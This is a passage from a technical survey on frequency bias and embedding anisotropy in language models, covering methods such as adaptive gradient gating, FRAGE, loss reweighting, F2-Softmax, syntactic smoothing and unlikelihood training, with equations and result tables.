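This pulls the singular values towards a curve that falls slowly. With $\gamma = 0.6$, for example, the target for the hundredth singular value is about 6% of the target for the first. A curve based on an exponential function worked about equally well.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Transformer-XL, a transformer that can draw on text from before the current segment. On WikiText-103, the 151-million-parameter version had a test perplexity of 23.2, compared with a published 24.0, and $I(W)$ rose from 0.24 to 0.63. On WikiText-2, an AWD-LSTM reached a perplexity of 62.9, which is 2.9 better than the published baseline but only 1.4 better than the baseline Zhang and colleagues trained. Each pass through the data took 15% to 24% longer.

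The method works by limiting isotropy as well as increasing it. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced the falling curve with penalties from image generation that push all singular values towards the largest, which spreads the embeddings almost equally in all directions. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 66.0 with the original crowded embeddings to 72.5 with one penalty and 94.8 with another, while the falling curve lowered it to 63.7 in the same setting.

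### Hiding frequency from a discriminator

Gong, He and colleagues (2018), in *FRAGE*, tried to remove information about frequency from the embeddings. They counted the top 20% of the vocabulary as frequent and the rest as rare, and examined the embeddings from word2vec and from a translation transformer. In both, more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, and most were unrelated in meaning. The neighbours of "Peking" in word2vec included "quickest" and "multicellular", while "Beijing" was far away.

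Their remedy trains a second, small network alongside the model. This discriminator reads an embedding and estimates the probability $D(w)$ that it belongs to a rare token. With $F$ for the set of frequent tokens and $R$ for the rare ones, its loss is

$$L_D = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} \ln D(w_i) + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \ln\left(1 - D(w_i)\right).$$

The discriminator learns to minimise $L_D$ by giving frequent tokens a $D$ near 0 and rare tokens a $D$ near 1. The main model minimises $L - \lambda L_D$, so it adjusts the embeddings to raise $L_D$ as well as to lower $L$. Training alternates between the two. If the embeddings no longer reveal whether a token is rare or frequent, the discriminator can do no better than $D = 0.5$ for every token.

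For language modelling and translation, the discriminator was a logistic regression, which can only separate the groups with a flat boundary. With this loss, it can do no better than guessing if and only if the two groups have the same average embedding. The method therefore brings the group averages together but does not remove all information about frequency from the embeddings.

In an output layer, the average logit of a group of tokens is the dot product of its average embedding with the hidden state, plus its average output bias. If rare and frequent tokens had the same average embedding, a model without output biases would give both groups the same average logit in every context, although rare tokens should usually have lower logits. A model with output biases could store the difference in those biases. Gong and colleagues used a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$), which allows the average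 embeddings to differ somewhat.

They reported better results than their baselines on all ten datasets, which covered word similarity, language modelling, translation and text classification. *Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning with Frequency-induced Adversarial Tuning and Incomplete Sentence Filtering* (2023) later applied the same idea to a pretrained model that represents whole sentences as vectors. It trained this model and the discriminator in one pass by reversing the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reached the main model.

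### Adaptive gradient gating

Yu and colleagues objected that these penalties also disturb the embeddings of frequent tokens, which the model has already learned well. Their own method, adaptive gradient gating, changes only the updates to rare tokens. At each training step it works as follows:

1. Count how often each token appeared in the last $K$ steps, where $K$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data. A token with count $a$ is rare if $a/K$ is below a threshold $\alpha$.
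2. Where the correct token is not rare, multiply the push on each rare embedding by the first gate, $g_1 = a/K$.
3. Where the correct token is a different rare token, multiply the push by the second gate, $g_2 = \min(a/\bar a,\, 1)$, where $\bar a$ is the average count of the rare tokens.
4. Leave the pull on the correct token's embedding as it is.

In the language-modelling experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.03 and a batch held up to 32,000 tokens, so a token counted as rare if it made up less than about a millionth of the text. Suppose a token appeared 32 times in the last 3,200 steps and the average rare token appeared 64 times. The first gate is then 0.01 and the second is 0.5. Frequent tokens therefore push this token's embedding away with a hundredth of the usual force, and other rare tokens push it away with half the usual force.

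The loss has to apply the gates to the output embeddings without weakening the training of the rest of the network. It therefore includes the cross-entropy twice:

$$-\ln p_c^{(0)} - \ln p_c^{(g)}.$$

Both terms have the same value but different gradients. The first treats the output embeddings as constants, so its full gradient trains only the rest of the network. The second treats the hidden state as a constant and trains only the output embeddings, through whichever gate applies at that position.

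Yu and colleagues tested the method, alone and together with unlikelihood training, on the 358-million-parameter model described earlier. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of chosen unwanted tokens. Each row comes from a single training run.

| Training | Perplexity: frequent | Medium | Rare | Overall | Distinct rare tokens predicted | Distinct tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
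| Ordinary | 13.30 | 146.5 | 438.7 | 15.51 | 91 | 13,143 |
| Gating | 13.35 | 146.4 | 75.4 | 15.51 | 345 | 13,737 |
| Unlikelihood | 14.05 | 125.2 | 385.6 | 16.17 | 97 | 14,026 |
| Both | 14.17 | 125.9 | 71.5 | 16.25 | 453 | 14,962 |
| Human text | – | – | – | – | 300 | 18,290 |

Gating cut perplexity on rare tokens to about a sixth, while overall perplexity stayed the same. Most of the improvement came from the first gate. Without it, the number of distinct tokens the model predicted fell to 13,018, and $I(W)$ fell from 0.81 under full gating to about its ordinary value of 0.37. Without the second gate, the model still predicted 13,682 distinct tokens. Fixing the list of rare tokens after the first pass, instead of updating it at every step, gave 13,614.

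### How much the rare tokens gained

The group figures reveal how little of the text is at stake. Gating raised the average loss on frequent tokens by $\ln(13.35/13.30) \approx 0.0038$ and lowered the loss on rare tokens by $\ln(438.7/75.4) \approx 1.76$. The two changes cancelled out in the overall loss. Frequent tokens make up about 94% of the text, so the share $r$ of rare tokens must satisfy

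$$0.94 \times 0.0038 \approx r \times 1.76,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.2\%$. (Rounding in the published figures allows anything from about 0.1% to 0.3%.) A large improvement on one token in 500 was worth as much to the overall loss as a tiny deterioration on the other 499.

Some of the improvement probably came from making rare tokens more likely in every context. After gating, the model had a lower perplexity on rare tokens (75) than on medium-frequency ones (146), although it had seen far fewer examples of the rare ones. Names that recur in an article can make rare tokens easy to predict, but that was equally true before gating.

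The gates themselves tend to cause such an increase. Under ordinary training, pulls and pushes balance when a token's average probability equals its frequency $f$. The first gate equals the token's average number of appearances per batch, which is $fB$ for a batch of $B$ tokens. If the rest of the network stayed fixed, the weakened pushes would balance the pulls only at an average probability of about $f/(fB) = 1/B$, which is 1 in 32,000 for every gated token, however rare. If the rarest 20% of the vocabulary all reached this level, they would take up 28% of the total probability. That can't have happened, because overall perplexity did not change, so the rest of the network, which still receives the full gradient, must keep these tokens' probabilities lower.

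However, a general increase in rare tokens' probabilities may not explain the whole improvement. If the ordinary model had given rare tokens the right total probability, 0.2%, multiplying all their probabilities by 5.8 would have produced the new rare-token perplexity but raised overall perplexity from 15.51 to about 15.6. Overall perplexity did not rise, so either the ordinary model had given rare tokens too little probability, or gating also helped to put that probability in the right contexts. With one run per method, a difference of 0.1 could also be chance.

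The 345 distinct rare tokens are not a clear success either. The human text contains only 300, so at least 45 of the tokens the model predicted never occur in it, and every prediction of those was wrong. When gating was combined with unlikelihood training, the model predicted 453 distinct rare tokens, of which at least 153 were wrong every time. Even a perfect model should predict fewer distinct rare tokens than the human text contains. The rise from 91 to 345 shows that the model now predicts many more of the rare tokens, but exceeding the human figure suggests that it predicts some of them too readily. Counting only correct predictions, as Dudy and Bedrick did, would have shown whether it got more rare tokens right. Among medium tokens, gating raised the count only from 3,945 to 4,287, compared with 7,146 in the human text.

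There is better evidence that the rare embeddings became more meaningful. Under ordinary training, the nearest neighbours of "policymakers" included "Steam", "death" and "reason". With gating, they were "politicians", "environmentalists", "activists", "planners" and "economists". Yu and colleagues chose only three rare tokens from this text, but scores on four sets of word pairs also rose. The rise was smallest on the set of rare words, from 32.1 to 36.4, and largest on a general set, from 35.5 to 65.5. A shift common to the whole vocabulary's embeddings distorts cosine similarity, which these scores use, so removing the shift may explain much of the larger rise.

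The generated samples also became more varied. The continuation of the article about the Australian air force squadron contained 48 different tokens instead of 15. But the samples were not always accurate. In a passage about the Korean War, the model with gating wrote of a "North Korean People's Volunteer Army", although the People's Volunteer Army was Chinese.

### Comparing the translation scores

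Yu and colleagues collected BLEU scores for several of the methods on the WMT 2014 English–German test, with both the base and big versions of the original transformer. Their table also includes a 2019 method that adds adversarial noise to the output embeddings during training.

| Method | Base | Big |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (2017) | 27.30 | 28.40 |
| Cosine regularisation | 28.38 | 28.94 |
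| Adversarial noise | 28.43 | 29.52 |
| Spectrum control | 28.45 | 29.32 |
| Gradient gating | 28.70 | 29.81 |

All four methods beat the original transformer by 1.1 to 1.4 points in the base version, but the scores come from different papers. Gao and colleagues used the original developers' code and scored 27.3 before adding their penalty, so their base-version gain comes from a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues used different software and compared their results with the published 2017 scores, so part of their gain may come from the software, as happened with perplexity on WikiText-2.

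The ranking of the methods is even less certain. In the base version, the best and worst methods differ by only 0.32 BLEU points, and the papers do not report how much scores vary between training runs. We also cannot tell from BLEU whether the gains have anything to do with rare tokens. In an earlier version of their paper, Yu and colleagues reached 28.0 by never training the rare embeddings.

### Whether isotropy is a good goal

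The case for these methods assumes that evenly spread embeddings are better. Two studies from 2024 dispute this, using a stricter measure called IsoScore. IsoScore compares the variance of a set of vectors along perpendicular directions. It is 1 if the variance is equal in all of them and close to 0 if nearly all the variance is along one. Unlike $I(W)$ and the average cosine similarity, it does not depend on the vectors' mean.

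In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue that isotropy conflicts with clustering. In their simplified derivation, which expresses variance in terms of the distances between pairs of points, isotropy requires all points to be far apart. Good clusters require points with different labels to be far apart but points with the same label to be close together. A linear classifier also works best when all points with the same label coincide. Isotropy and good clustering can both be fully achieved only if every point has its own label.

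The experiments adjusted ready-made sentence and word vectors to make them easier to classify, and tracked the clarity of their clusters and their isotropy over 1,000 updates. As the clusters became clearer, isotropy fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98 in four tasks. The experiments covered only the vectors being trained, not predictions on new data.

The conflict does not hold in general, because it depends on the number of clusters. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square have equal variance in both directions, so they are perfectly isotropic. But two tight clusters vary along only one line, and three along only a plane. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, like those of the sentence vectors in these experiments, so few clusters cannot be isotropic. A text generator must separate tens of thousands of tokens in a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, so its hidden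 states could in principle form clusters and still spread evenly.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2024), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested the effect on performance. They developed a version of IsoScore that works on small batches and used it in the loss:

$$L + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}).$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the vectors inside the network more isotropic, and a negative one makes them less isotropic. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine language-understanding tasks with five random seeds each. With a negative $\lambda$, the average score beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and fell short in five. Most of the gains were below one percentage point, and the method had some advantage because it had two extra settings to tune. Raising isotropy tended to lower the scores.

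They also tested the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues on the last layer's vectors. It moved the mean towards zero, but IsoScore stayed between 0.004 and 0.007 on one of the tasks. We would expect this because the penalty depends only on the sum of the directions, as the shortcut for computing it shows.

The evidence for and against isotropy therefore largely concerns different properties of the embeddings. Cosine regularisation and the first step of all-but-the-top move the mean, while Mickus and colleagues and Rudman and Eickhoff study how the vectors spread around it. Mickus and colleagues add that the tasks on which isotropy has helped, such as rating word similarity or matching sentences across languages, mostly need graded comparisons, which clusters disrupt. Neither group trained a text generator or examined the output embeddings of one, and Rudman and Eickhoff caution that their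 results cover only fine-tuning. The most relevant evidence for text generators is still the spectrum-control experiment, in which a moderate spread lowered perplexity and an almost even one raised it sharply.

Most current models may have little crowding left for a cosine penalty to remove. *Kronecker Embeddings* measured the input embeddings of six models and found an average cosine similarity of 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B, and between 0.01 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-1B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The earlier translation transformer of Yu and colleagues had an average of 0.53. The mean embedding of GPT-OSS-120B has a length of 22, compared with less than 0.4 for most of the others, so its $I(W)$ would be close to zero. But its individual embeddings are also long, and they point in widely different directions. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 do not use weight tying, so their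 output embeddings, which the study did not measure, could be more crowded than their input embeddings.

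## Giving rare tokens more weight in the loss

A more direct remedy is to multiply the loss on each token by a weight that is larger for rare tokens. This makes the model learn more from each occurrence of a rare token, but it also changes the probabilities the model converges to.

### How weights change the best prediction

Suppose that in some context the true probability of token $i$ is $q_i$, and training multiplies the loss by $w_i$ wherever token $i$ is correct. The expected loss in that context is $-\sum_i w_i q_i \ln p_i$, and its slope with respect to the token's logit is

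$$p_i \sum_j w_j q_j - w_i q_i.$$

The slope is zero when

$$p_i = \frac{w_i q_i}{\sum_j w_j q_j},$$

so the best prediction is proportional to the weight times the true probability. If a frequent token has a true probability of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and a rare token has 0.1 and a weight of 3, the products are 0.9 and 0.3. The model should then predict 0.75 and 0.25, and ordinary sampling would produce the rare token two and a half times as often as people do.

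Only the ratios between weights affect this result. Weights of 1 and 3 give the same optimum as weights of ⅓ and 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes only the size of the gradient, which Adam largely cancels.

The distortion can offset a decoding method that favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the unweighted model would produce the rare token 1.2% of the time, and the weighted model 10%, which happens to be the human rate. But no fixed set of weights is right for every context. If the rare token's true probability were 40%, the weighted model would produce it 80% of the time at the same temperature.

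Subtracting $\ln w_i$ from each logit after training reverses the distortion, turning 0.75 and 0.25 back into 0.9 and 0.1. Weights could therefore in principle speed up the learning of rare tokens without making the model overuse them. None of the text-generation experiments below used this correction.

### Logit adjustment

In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) instead aim to minimise the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for each class, weighted equally.

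If $\pi_i$ is the overall frequency of class $i$, the best choice under the balanced error is the class with the highest $q_i/\pi_i$. A trained model's logits approximate $\ln q_i$ up to a constant, so it is enough to shift them:

$$z_i' = z_i - \tau \ln \pi_i,$$

with $\tau = 1$ in theory and tuned in practice. Alternatively, training can include the shift in the loss:

$$-\ln \frac{e^{z_c + \tau \ln \pi_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + \tau \ln \pi_j}}.$$

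During training, the term $\tau \ln \pi_i$ accounts for how common each class is, so the logits $z_i$ do not have to reflect it. The model then predicts from $z_i$ alone.

Weighting the loss by $1/\pi_i$ has the same optimum as the adjusted loss, but the two can differ in practice. Menon and colleagues point out that weights have little effect once a model fits its training data perfectly, because a loss of zero stays zero under any weight. The adjusted loss instead trains the model to leave a larger gap between logits when the correct class is rare and its competitor is common.

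Their experiments used images. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, the balanced error averaged over five runs was 38.7% with ordinary training, 34.0% with the shift applied after training and 33.6% with the adjusted loss.

The balanced error suits a species classifier, where a rare beetle may matter as much as a common one, but it is a poor goal for a text generator. In the Zipf example, the most common token is 50,000 times as frequent as the rarest. If their true probabilities in some context were 0.9999 and 0.0001, a full adjustment would raise the rarest token's probability to 83%. A partial adjustment is less drastic and resembles what Kobayashi and colleagues did when they weakened GPT-2's frequency term, a change that helped only the larger models.

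### Three ways to turn frequency into a weight

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, wanted chatbots to give fewer stock replies such as "I don't know". Their loss, called FACE, lowers the weight of common tokens. With $n_i$ for a token's count,

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{n_i}{\max_j n_j},$$

after which they rescale the weights to average 1. The version they preferred counts tokens in the model's own replies, so it penalises the words that the model overuses.

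Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Token-level Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation*, instead raise the weight of rare tokens and never go below 1. With $c_i$ for a token's count divided by the median count, they propose an exponential form and a "chi-square" form:

$$w_i = A e^{-T c_i} + 1, \qquad w_i = A c_i^2 e^{-T c_i} + 1.$$

They chose $A$ so that the weights stay between 1 and $e \approx 2.7$, and tuned $T$ for each language pair. The exponential weight keeps rising as tokens get rarer, while the chi-square weight peaks at $c_i = 2/T$ and then falls for rarer tokens, because the rarest tokens in a messy corpus are often noise.

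Shao (2025), in *Power-Law Decay Loss for Text Generation Finetuning*, proposes

$$w_i = \frac{1}{(n_i + \epsilon)^{\alpha}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Shao reports no experiments, so nothing yet shows that this loss improves generated text. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, its optimum is the same as that of logit adjustment with $\tau = \alpha$.

The table applies the formulas to the Zipf example with 50,000 tokens. It uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and $T = 0.35$, the value of $T$ that Gu and colleagues chose for Chinese–English. The power-law weights are relative to the most common token's weight.

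| Rank of the token | FACE | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 50 |
| 25,000 | 1.00 | 2.21 | 158 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 2.44 | 224 |

FACE acts almost entirely on the few most common tokens and hardly distinguishes rank 100 from rank 50,000. The exponential form acts mostly on rare tokens and hardly distinguishes the common ones. The power law covers the whole range, but its weights are so unequal that minimizing the loss would give probabilities far from the true ones. Shao warns that a large $\alpha$ could suppress function words and make the text less fluent.

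### Results in dialogue

Jiang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 30 million pairs of film subtitles and 904,000 exchanges from Twitter. With ordinary training, 72% of the model's replies to the subtitle test set began with "i", compared with 14% of the human replies in the training data. They attribute this to the loss, because common tokens contribute more to its total. But much of the excess could come from decoding, because the model used greedy search, which picks "i" whenever it is the most likely first word, even if its probability is only 20%.

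The model was first trained with cross-entropy and then fine-tuned with FACE. The table gives the number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of words generated.

| Training | Subtitles: distinct pairs | Subtitles: BLEU | Twitter: distinct pairs | Twitter: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.6% | 7.3 | 17.7% | 8.8 |
| Ordinary, plus fine-tuning without weights | 14.2% | 7.6 | 17.5% | 8.8 |
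| Ordinary, plus fine-tuning with FACE | 20.5% | 8.0 | 24.2% | 8.3 |

The middle row is the fair comparison. On subtitles, almost half of the apparent gain came from the extra training, which used smaller batches, and the rest came from the weights. On Twitter, all of it came from the weights. Human judges preferred the FACE reply in 39% of Twitter comparisons and the ordinary model's reply in 22%. Training with FACE from the start brought no consistent improvement, and Jiang and colleagues found it less stable than training with cross-entropy.

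Choi and colleagues later tested FACE on Wikipedia text. It reduced the overuse of frequent tokens but still produced too few very rare ones, as the table of weights would suggest. It also raised perplexity from 24.7 to 29.7.

Adding FACE to the ordinary loss reduces the relative difference between the weights of common and rare tokens. *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022) multiplies FACE by 1.5 before adding it, so a token's total weight is $1 + 1.5\,w_i$. The most common token then has a weight of 1 instead of 0, and rare tokens have a weight of about 2.5.

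### Results in translation

Gu and colleagues first trained a standard transformer normally, then trained it further at a low learning rate with token weights in the loss. Their baseline had the same extra training without the weights. They divided the test sentences into thirds by the average log frequency of their tokens.

| Translation | All sentences: equal weights | Exponential | Chi-square | Rarest third: equal weights | Exponential | Chi-square |
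|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 34.9 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| English–Romanian | 33.2 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| English–German | 27.2 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 26.1 | 26.0 |

BLEU rose most on the sentences with the rarest tokens and did not fall on those with the most common ones. For one Chinese sentence, the baseline wrote "mines" where the weighted systems correctly wrote "coalmines", which occurs only 43 times in the training data. The translations also used a more varied vocabulary. Their ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens rose from 0.0532 to as much as 0.0595, which closes about 40% of the gap to the human translations (0.0679).

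These gains may come from compensating for beam search rather than from more accurate model probabilities. All the systems used beam search, which tends to underuse rare tokens. Before reweighting, the rarest 30% of the vocabulary made up 0.48% of the Chinese–English system's output, about a third of the 1.47% in the human translations. Weights of up to 2.7 favor rare tokens by a similar factor. A comparison using ordinary sampling would help to settle whether the probabilities improved.

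Gu and colleagues also tested FACE's weights and focal loss, which multiplies the loss by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Both lowered BLEU on the Chinese–English validation set, from 45.5 to 45.3 and 44.9 respectively. Adding 1 to the focal weight raised it to 45.7. They concluded that no token should have a weight below 1, but the absolute size of the weights is unlikely to be the reason, since only their ratios affect the optimum. The better explanation is that weighting helps when the ratios are moderate and hurts when they are extreme. Adding 1 narrows the range of weights from 0–1 to 1–2, so no token can count more than twice as much as another.

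A weight based on frequency is the same in every context, although a rare token can be easy to predict. For example, "Aires" needs no extra weight after "Buenos". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Conditional Bilingual Mutual Information Based Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation*. They base their weights on the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities for the correct token, one from the translation model and the other from a language model given only the translation so far. This value measures how much the source sentence helps to predict the token.

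### Anti-focal loss

Raunak and colleagues also weight tokens by the model's confidence instead of their frequency, but in the opposite direction to focal loss. Their anti-focal loss is

$$-(1 + \alpha p)^{\gamma} \ln p,$$

with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha$ set to 0.5 or 1. Setting $\alpha = -1$ would give focal loss. They had found that about 40% of the tokens in beam search's final translations had probabilities below 0.75. They argued that punishing such unsure predictions too heavily makes the distribution too peaked for the search to work well.

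The third column of the table compares the loss at a probability of 0.6 with the loss at 0.9. The last column gives the predictions that minimise the expected loss when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Loss | Weight | Loss at 0.6 relative to 0.9 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 4.85 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Focal | $1-p$ | 19.39 | 0.77 and 0.23 |
| Anti-focal | $1+p$ | 4.08 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

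Anti-focal loss penalizes unsure predictions less, relative to confident ones, but its optimum is more peaked than the true distribution. A model at that optimum would make less likely tokens even rarer, which is the opposite of what Raunak and colleagues intended. A real network may stop well short of the optimum, so this does not rule out a benefit.

In their tests on nine language pairs, the better setting of $\alpha$ raised BLEU by 0.4 to 1.2 points over cross-entropy, while focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ lowered it on seven of the nine. Word-level accuracy also improved, especially for low-frequency words. But the comparison left out label smoothing, which matters more than the choice between these losses. The table covers the three groups of German sentences described earlier, and the BLEU scores given there came from the model in the last row, which was trained with label smoothing.

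| Training | Highest frequency | Medium | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 36.7 | 32.3 | 31.3 |
| Anti-focal | 37.1 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 38.6 | 34.1 | 33.0 |

Label smoothing improved all three groups more than anti-focal loss did.

Raunak and colleagues also tried correcting the trained model by dividing each output embedding by a power of its length. Frequent tokens tended to have longer embeddings in their model (a rank correlation of 0.43), so this favours rare ones. A mild version raised BLEU on seven of the nine pairs. The method depends on the optimiser, though. In image classifiers, Menon and colleagues found a strong link between length and class frequency after gradient descent with momentum, but the link was absent or reversed after Adam.

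### F2-Softmax

Choi and colleagues leave the weights alone and split each prediction into two steps. Their F2-Softmax first predicts a frequency class $C$ and then a token within it:

$$p(i) = p(C) \times p(i \mid C).$$

Each step has its own softmax, and both use the same hidden state. The loss is still the cross-entropy of the correct token, so the best prediction is still the true probability.

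The classes come from a procedure called MefMax:

1. Sort the vocabulary from most to least frequent.
2. For a given number of classes $K$, cut the list so that each class makes up about $1/K$ of the text.
3. Measure how even the frequencies are, both between the classes and within each one, using entropy divided by its maximum.
4. Repeat for every possible $K$ and keep the one with the most even result.

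Four classes would split the Zipf example at about ranks 10, 170 and 2,900. The most common token in the vocabulary is 50,000 times as frequent as the rarest, but within any class the ratio is at most about 17. Rare tokens also receive far fewer of the pushes described earlier, because the second softmax covers only the correct token's class. A token in the last class is pushed away at a quarter of the positions instead of nearly all of them.

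At generation time, the method first draws a class and then picks a token from that class, which changes the effect of top-$k$ sampling. In the earlier example with one frequent token at 0.6 and ten rare ones at 0.04 each, top-3 sampling produced a rare token in 118 of 1,000 contexts. If the rare tokens formed their own class, the model would draw that class in 400 of those contexts, as often as people use those tokens, and the cut-off would only limit which rare tokens it could choose.

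On WikiText-103 with top-3 sampling, the shares of frequent and rare tokens came within 6% of those in human text, while the ordinary model's shares were off by 34% and 40%, respectively. The number of distinct tokens rose from 8,480 to 15,700, slightly more than the 15,200 in human text, and perplexity rose only from 24.7 to 25.6.

Most of this improvement probably comes from the new way of choosing tokens. Choi and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Korean song lyrics:

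| Training | Generation | Distinct tokens | Divergence from human token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 22,400 | 0.34 |
| F2-Softmax | Ordinary | 22,600 | 0.31 |
| F2-Softmax | Class first | 25,200 | 0.13 |
| Human text | – | 27,900 | – |

The training method alone accounts for 200 of the 2,800 additional tokens.

Generating tokens in the right proportions also does not guarantee that they appear in the right places. Choi and colleagues measured the overlap between three-token sequences in generated and human text. On WikiText-103 with top-3 sampling, F2-Softmax scored 26.4 and the ordinary model 24.3. With top-20 sampling, F2-Softmax scored 25.2 and the ordinary model 27.8. F2-Softmax also used 17,100 distinct tokens in that setting, well above the human number. Part of its advantage therefore depends on a narrow cut-off that puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage.

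### Syntactic smoothing

Diehl Martinez and colleagues propose a variant of label smoothing called syntactic smoothing. Instead of spreading part of the target evenly over the vocabulary, it gives most of that part to tokens with a similar grammatical use, so a rare verb learns something whenever another verb is correct. Before training, a program labels each word in the text with one of twelve parts of speech. Each token then has a list of twelve counts, and the similarity $s$ of two tokens is the cosine similarity of their lists. If $c$ is the correct token, the target is

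$$t_i = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if } i = c, \\[4pt] \alpha\,\dfrac{e^{s(i,c)/0.025}}{\sum_j e^{s(j,c)/0.025}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The small divisor makes the method selective. A token with a similarity of 1 gets about 55 times the share of one with 0.9.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues tested it on their small model, an 8-layer version of RoBERTa. The table shows the model's frequency bias on the grammar test described earlier. A positive value means the model is more accurate when the correct sentence has the more common tokens.

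| Training | $\alpha$ | Bias (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 9.8 | 71.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.2 | 5.5 | 73.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.5 | 2.7 | 73.0% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.2 | 2.9 | 73.2% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.5 | −0.2 | 72.1% |
| Syntactic smoothing, reduced to zero during training | 0.5 | 5.7 | 72.3% |

Syntactic smoothing at 0.5 removed the bias, but plain label smoothing also removed most of it. If accuracy on the middle third of pairs stayed the same, the overall scores suggest that both methods at 0.5 raised accuracy by roughly 6 points on pairs where the correct sentence has the rarer tokens. On pairs where it has the more common tokens, accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points with syntactic smoothing and 1 point with label smoothing. The complete removal of the bias would then be due as much to worse results on common tokens as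 to the grammatical information. It also depends on how similarity is measured, since with another standard measure the bias at 0.5 was 3.6, higher than with plain label smoothing.

So much smoothing would make a text generator much worse. With $\alpha = 0.5$, even a token that is certain in context has a target probability of only 0.5, so a model that met its targets would have nearly twice the perplexity. Reducing $\alpha$ to zero during training avoids this, but it left more than half of the bias in place. Diehl Martinez and colleagues have tested the method only on a model that fills gaps in existing text, not on models that write from left to right.

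## Unlikelihood losses and the case of radiology reports

Reweighted losses change how much a model learns from the correct token. An unlikelihood loss instead lowers the probability of selected tokens that the model should not choose at a given position. The original version is designed to reduce repetition and affects frequent words only indirectly. A later version, built for chest X-ray reports, penalises frequent tokens directly.

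### The token-level loss

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) tried to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model continued a passage about a song in several languages, it was soon writing only the word "Portuguese" over and over. That word is not especially common, so repetition is a different fault from frequency bias, although the two often occur together.

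At each position, their loss adds a penalty for a set $U$ of unwanted tokens to the cross-entropy of the correct token $c$:

$$L = -\ln p_c \;-\; \alpha \sum_{u \in U} \ln(1 - p_u).$$

The penalty is zero if the model gives the unwanted tokens no probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches 1. The set $U$ contains every token that has already occurred in the text, except the correct one. With a single unwanted token $u$, the slope of the loss for each logit is

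$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} (1+\alpha)\,p_u & \text{if } i = u, \\[4pt] p_i\left(1 - \alpha\,\dfrac{p_u}{1-p_u}\right) - y_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others.

Suppose a text reads "The squadron is responsible for air defence and air", the correct next word is "transport", and the model can choose only among three words. Of these, only "defence" has already appeared in the text. The table shows the effect of shifting the logits by one full step, with $\alpha = 1$.

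| Token | Probability | Slope, cross-entropy | Slope, unlikelihood | After a cross-entropy step | After an unlikelihood step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| defence | 0.60 | +0.60 | +1.20 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| transport | 0.30 | −0.70 | −1.15 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| rescue | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on "defence". It also raises the logit of "rescue", an equally wrong token, because the probability taken from "defence" is redistributed among the other tokens. With $\alpha = 1$, this happens whenever the unwanted token has a probability above one half.

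The penalty also changes the best prediction. If a word from the context has a true probability $q$ of coming next and is the only candidate for the penalty, the expected loss is lowest at

$$p = \frac{q}{q + (1+\alpha)(1-q)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the optimal model halves the odds of the repeated word, so it predicts one third when the true probability is 0.5. Doubling the weight of all other tokens in the loss would give the same optimum.

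The loss has no term for a token's frequency. It penalises common words more only because they are more likely to be in the context. Welleck and colleagues trained on sequences of 1,536 tokens. If the tokens of the Zipf example were scattered at random, the text before the last position would almost certainly contain the most common token, and would contain the token at rank 100 in 74% of cases and the token at rank 10,000 in 1.3%. But rare words cluster in real text. A surname that appears once in an article tends to recur, and after its first appearance the loss penalises it at every position where it is not the next word, just as it penalises "the".

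### The sequence-level loss and its results

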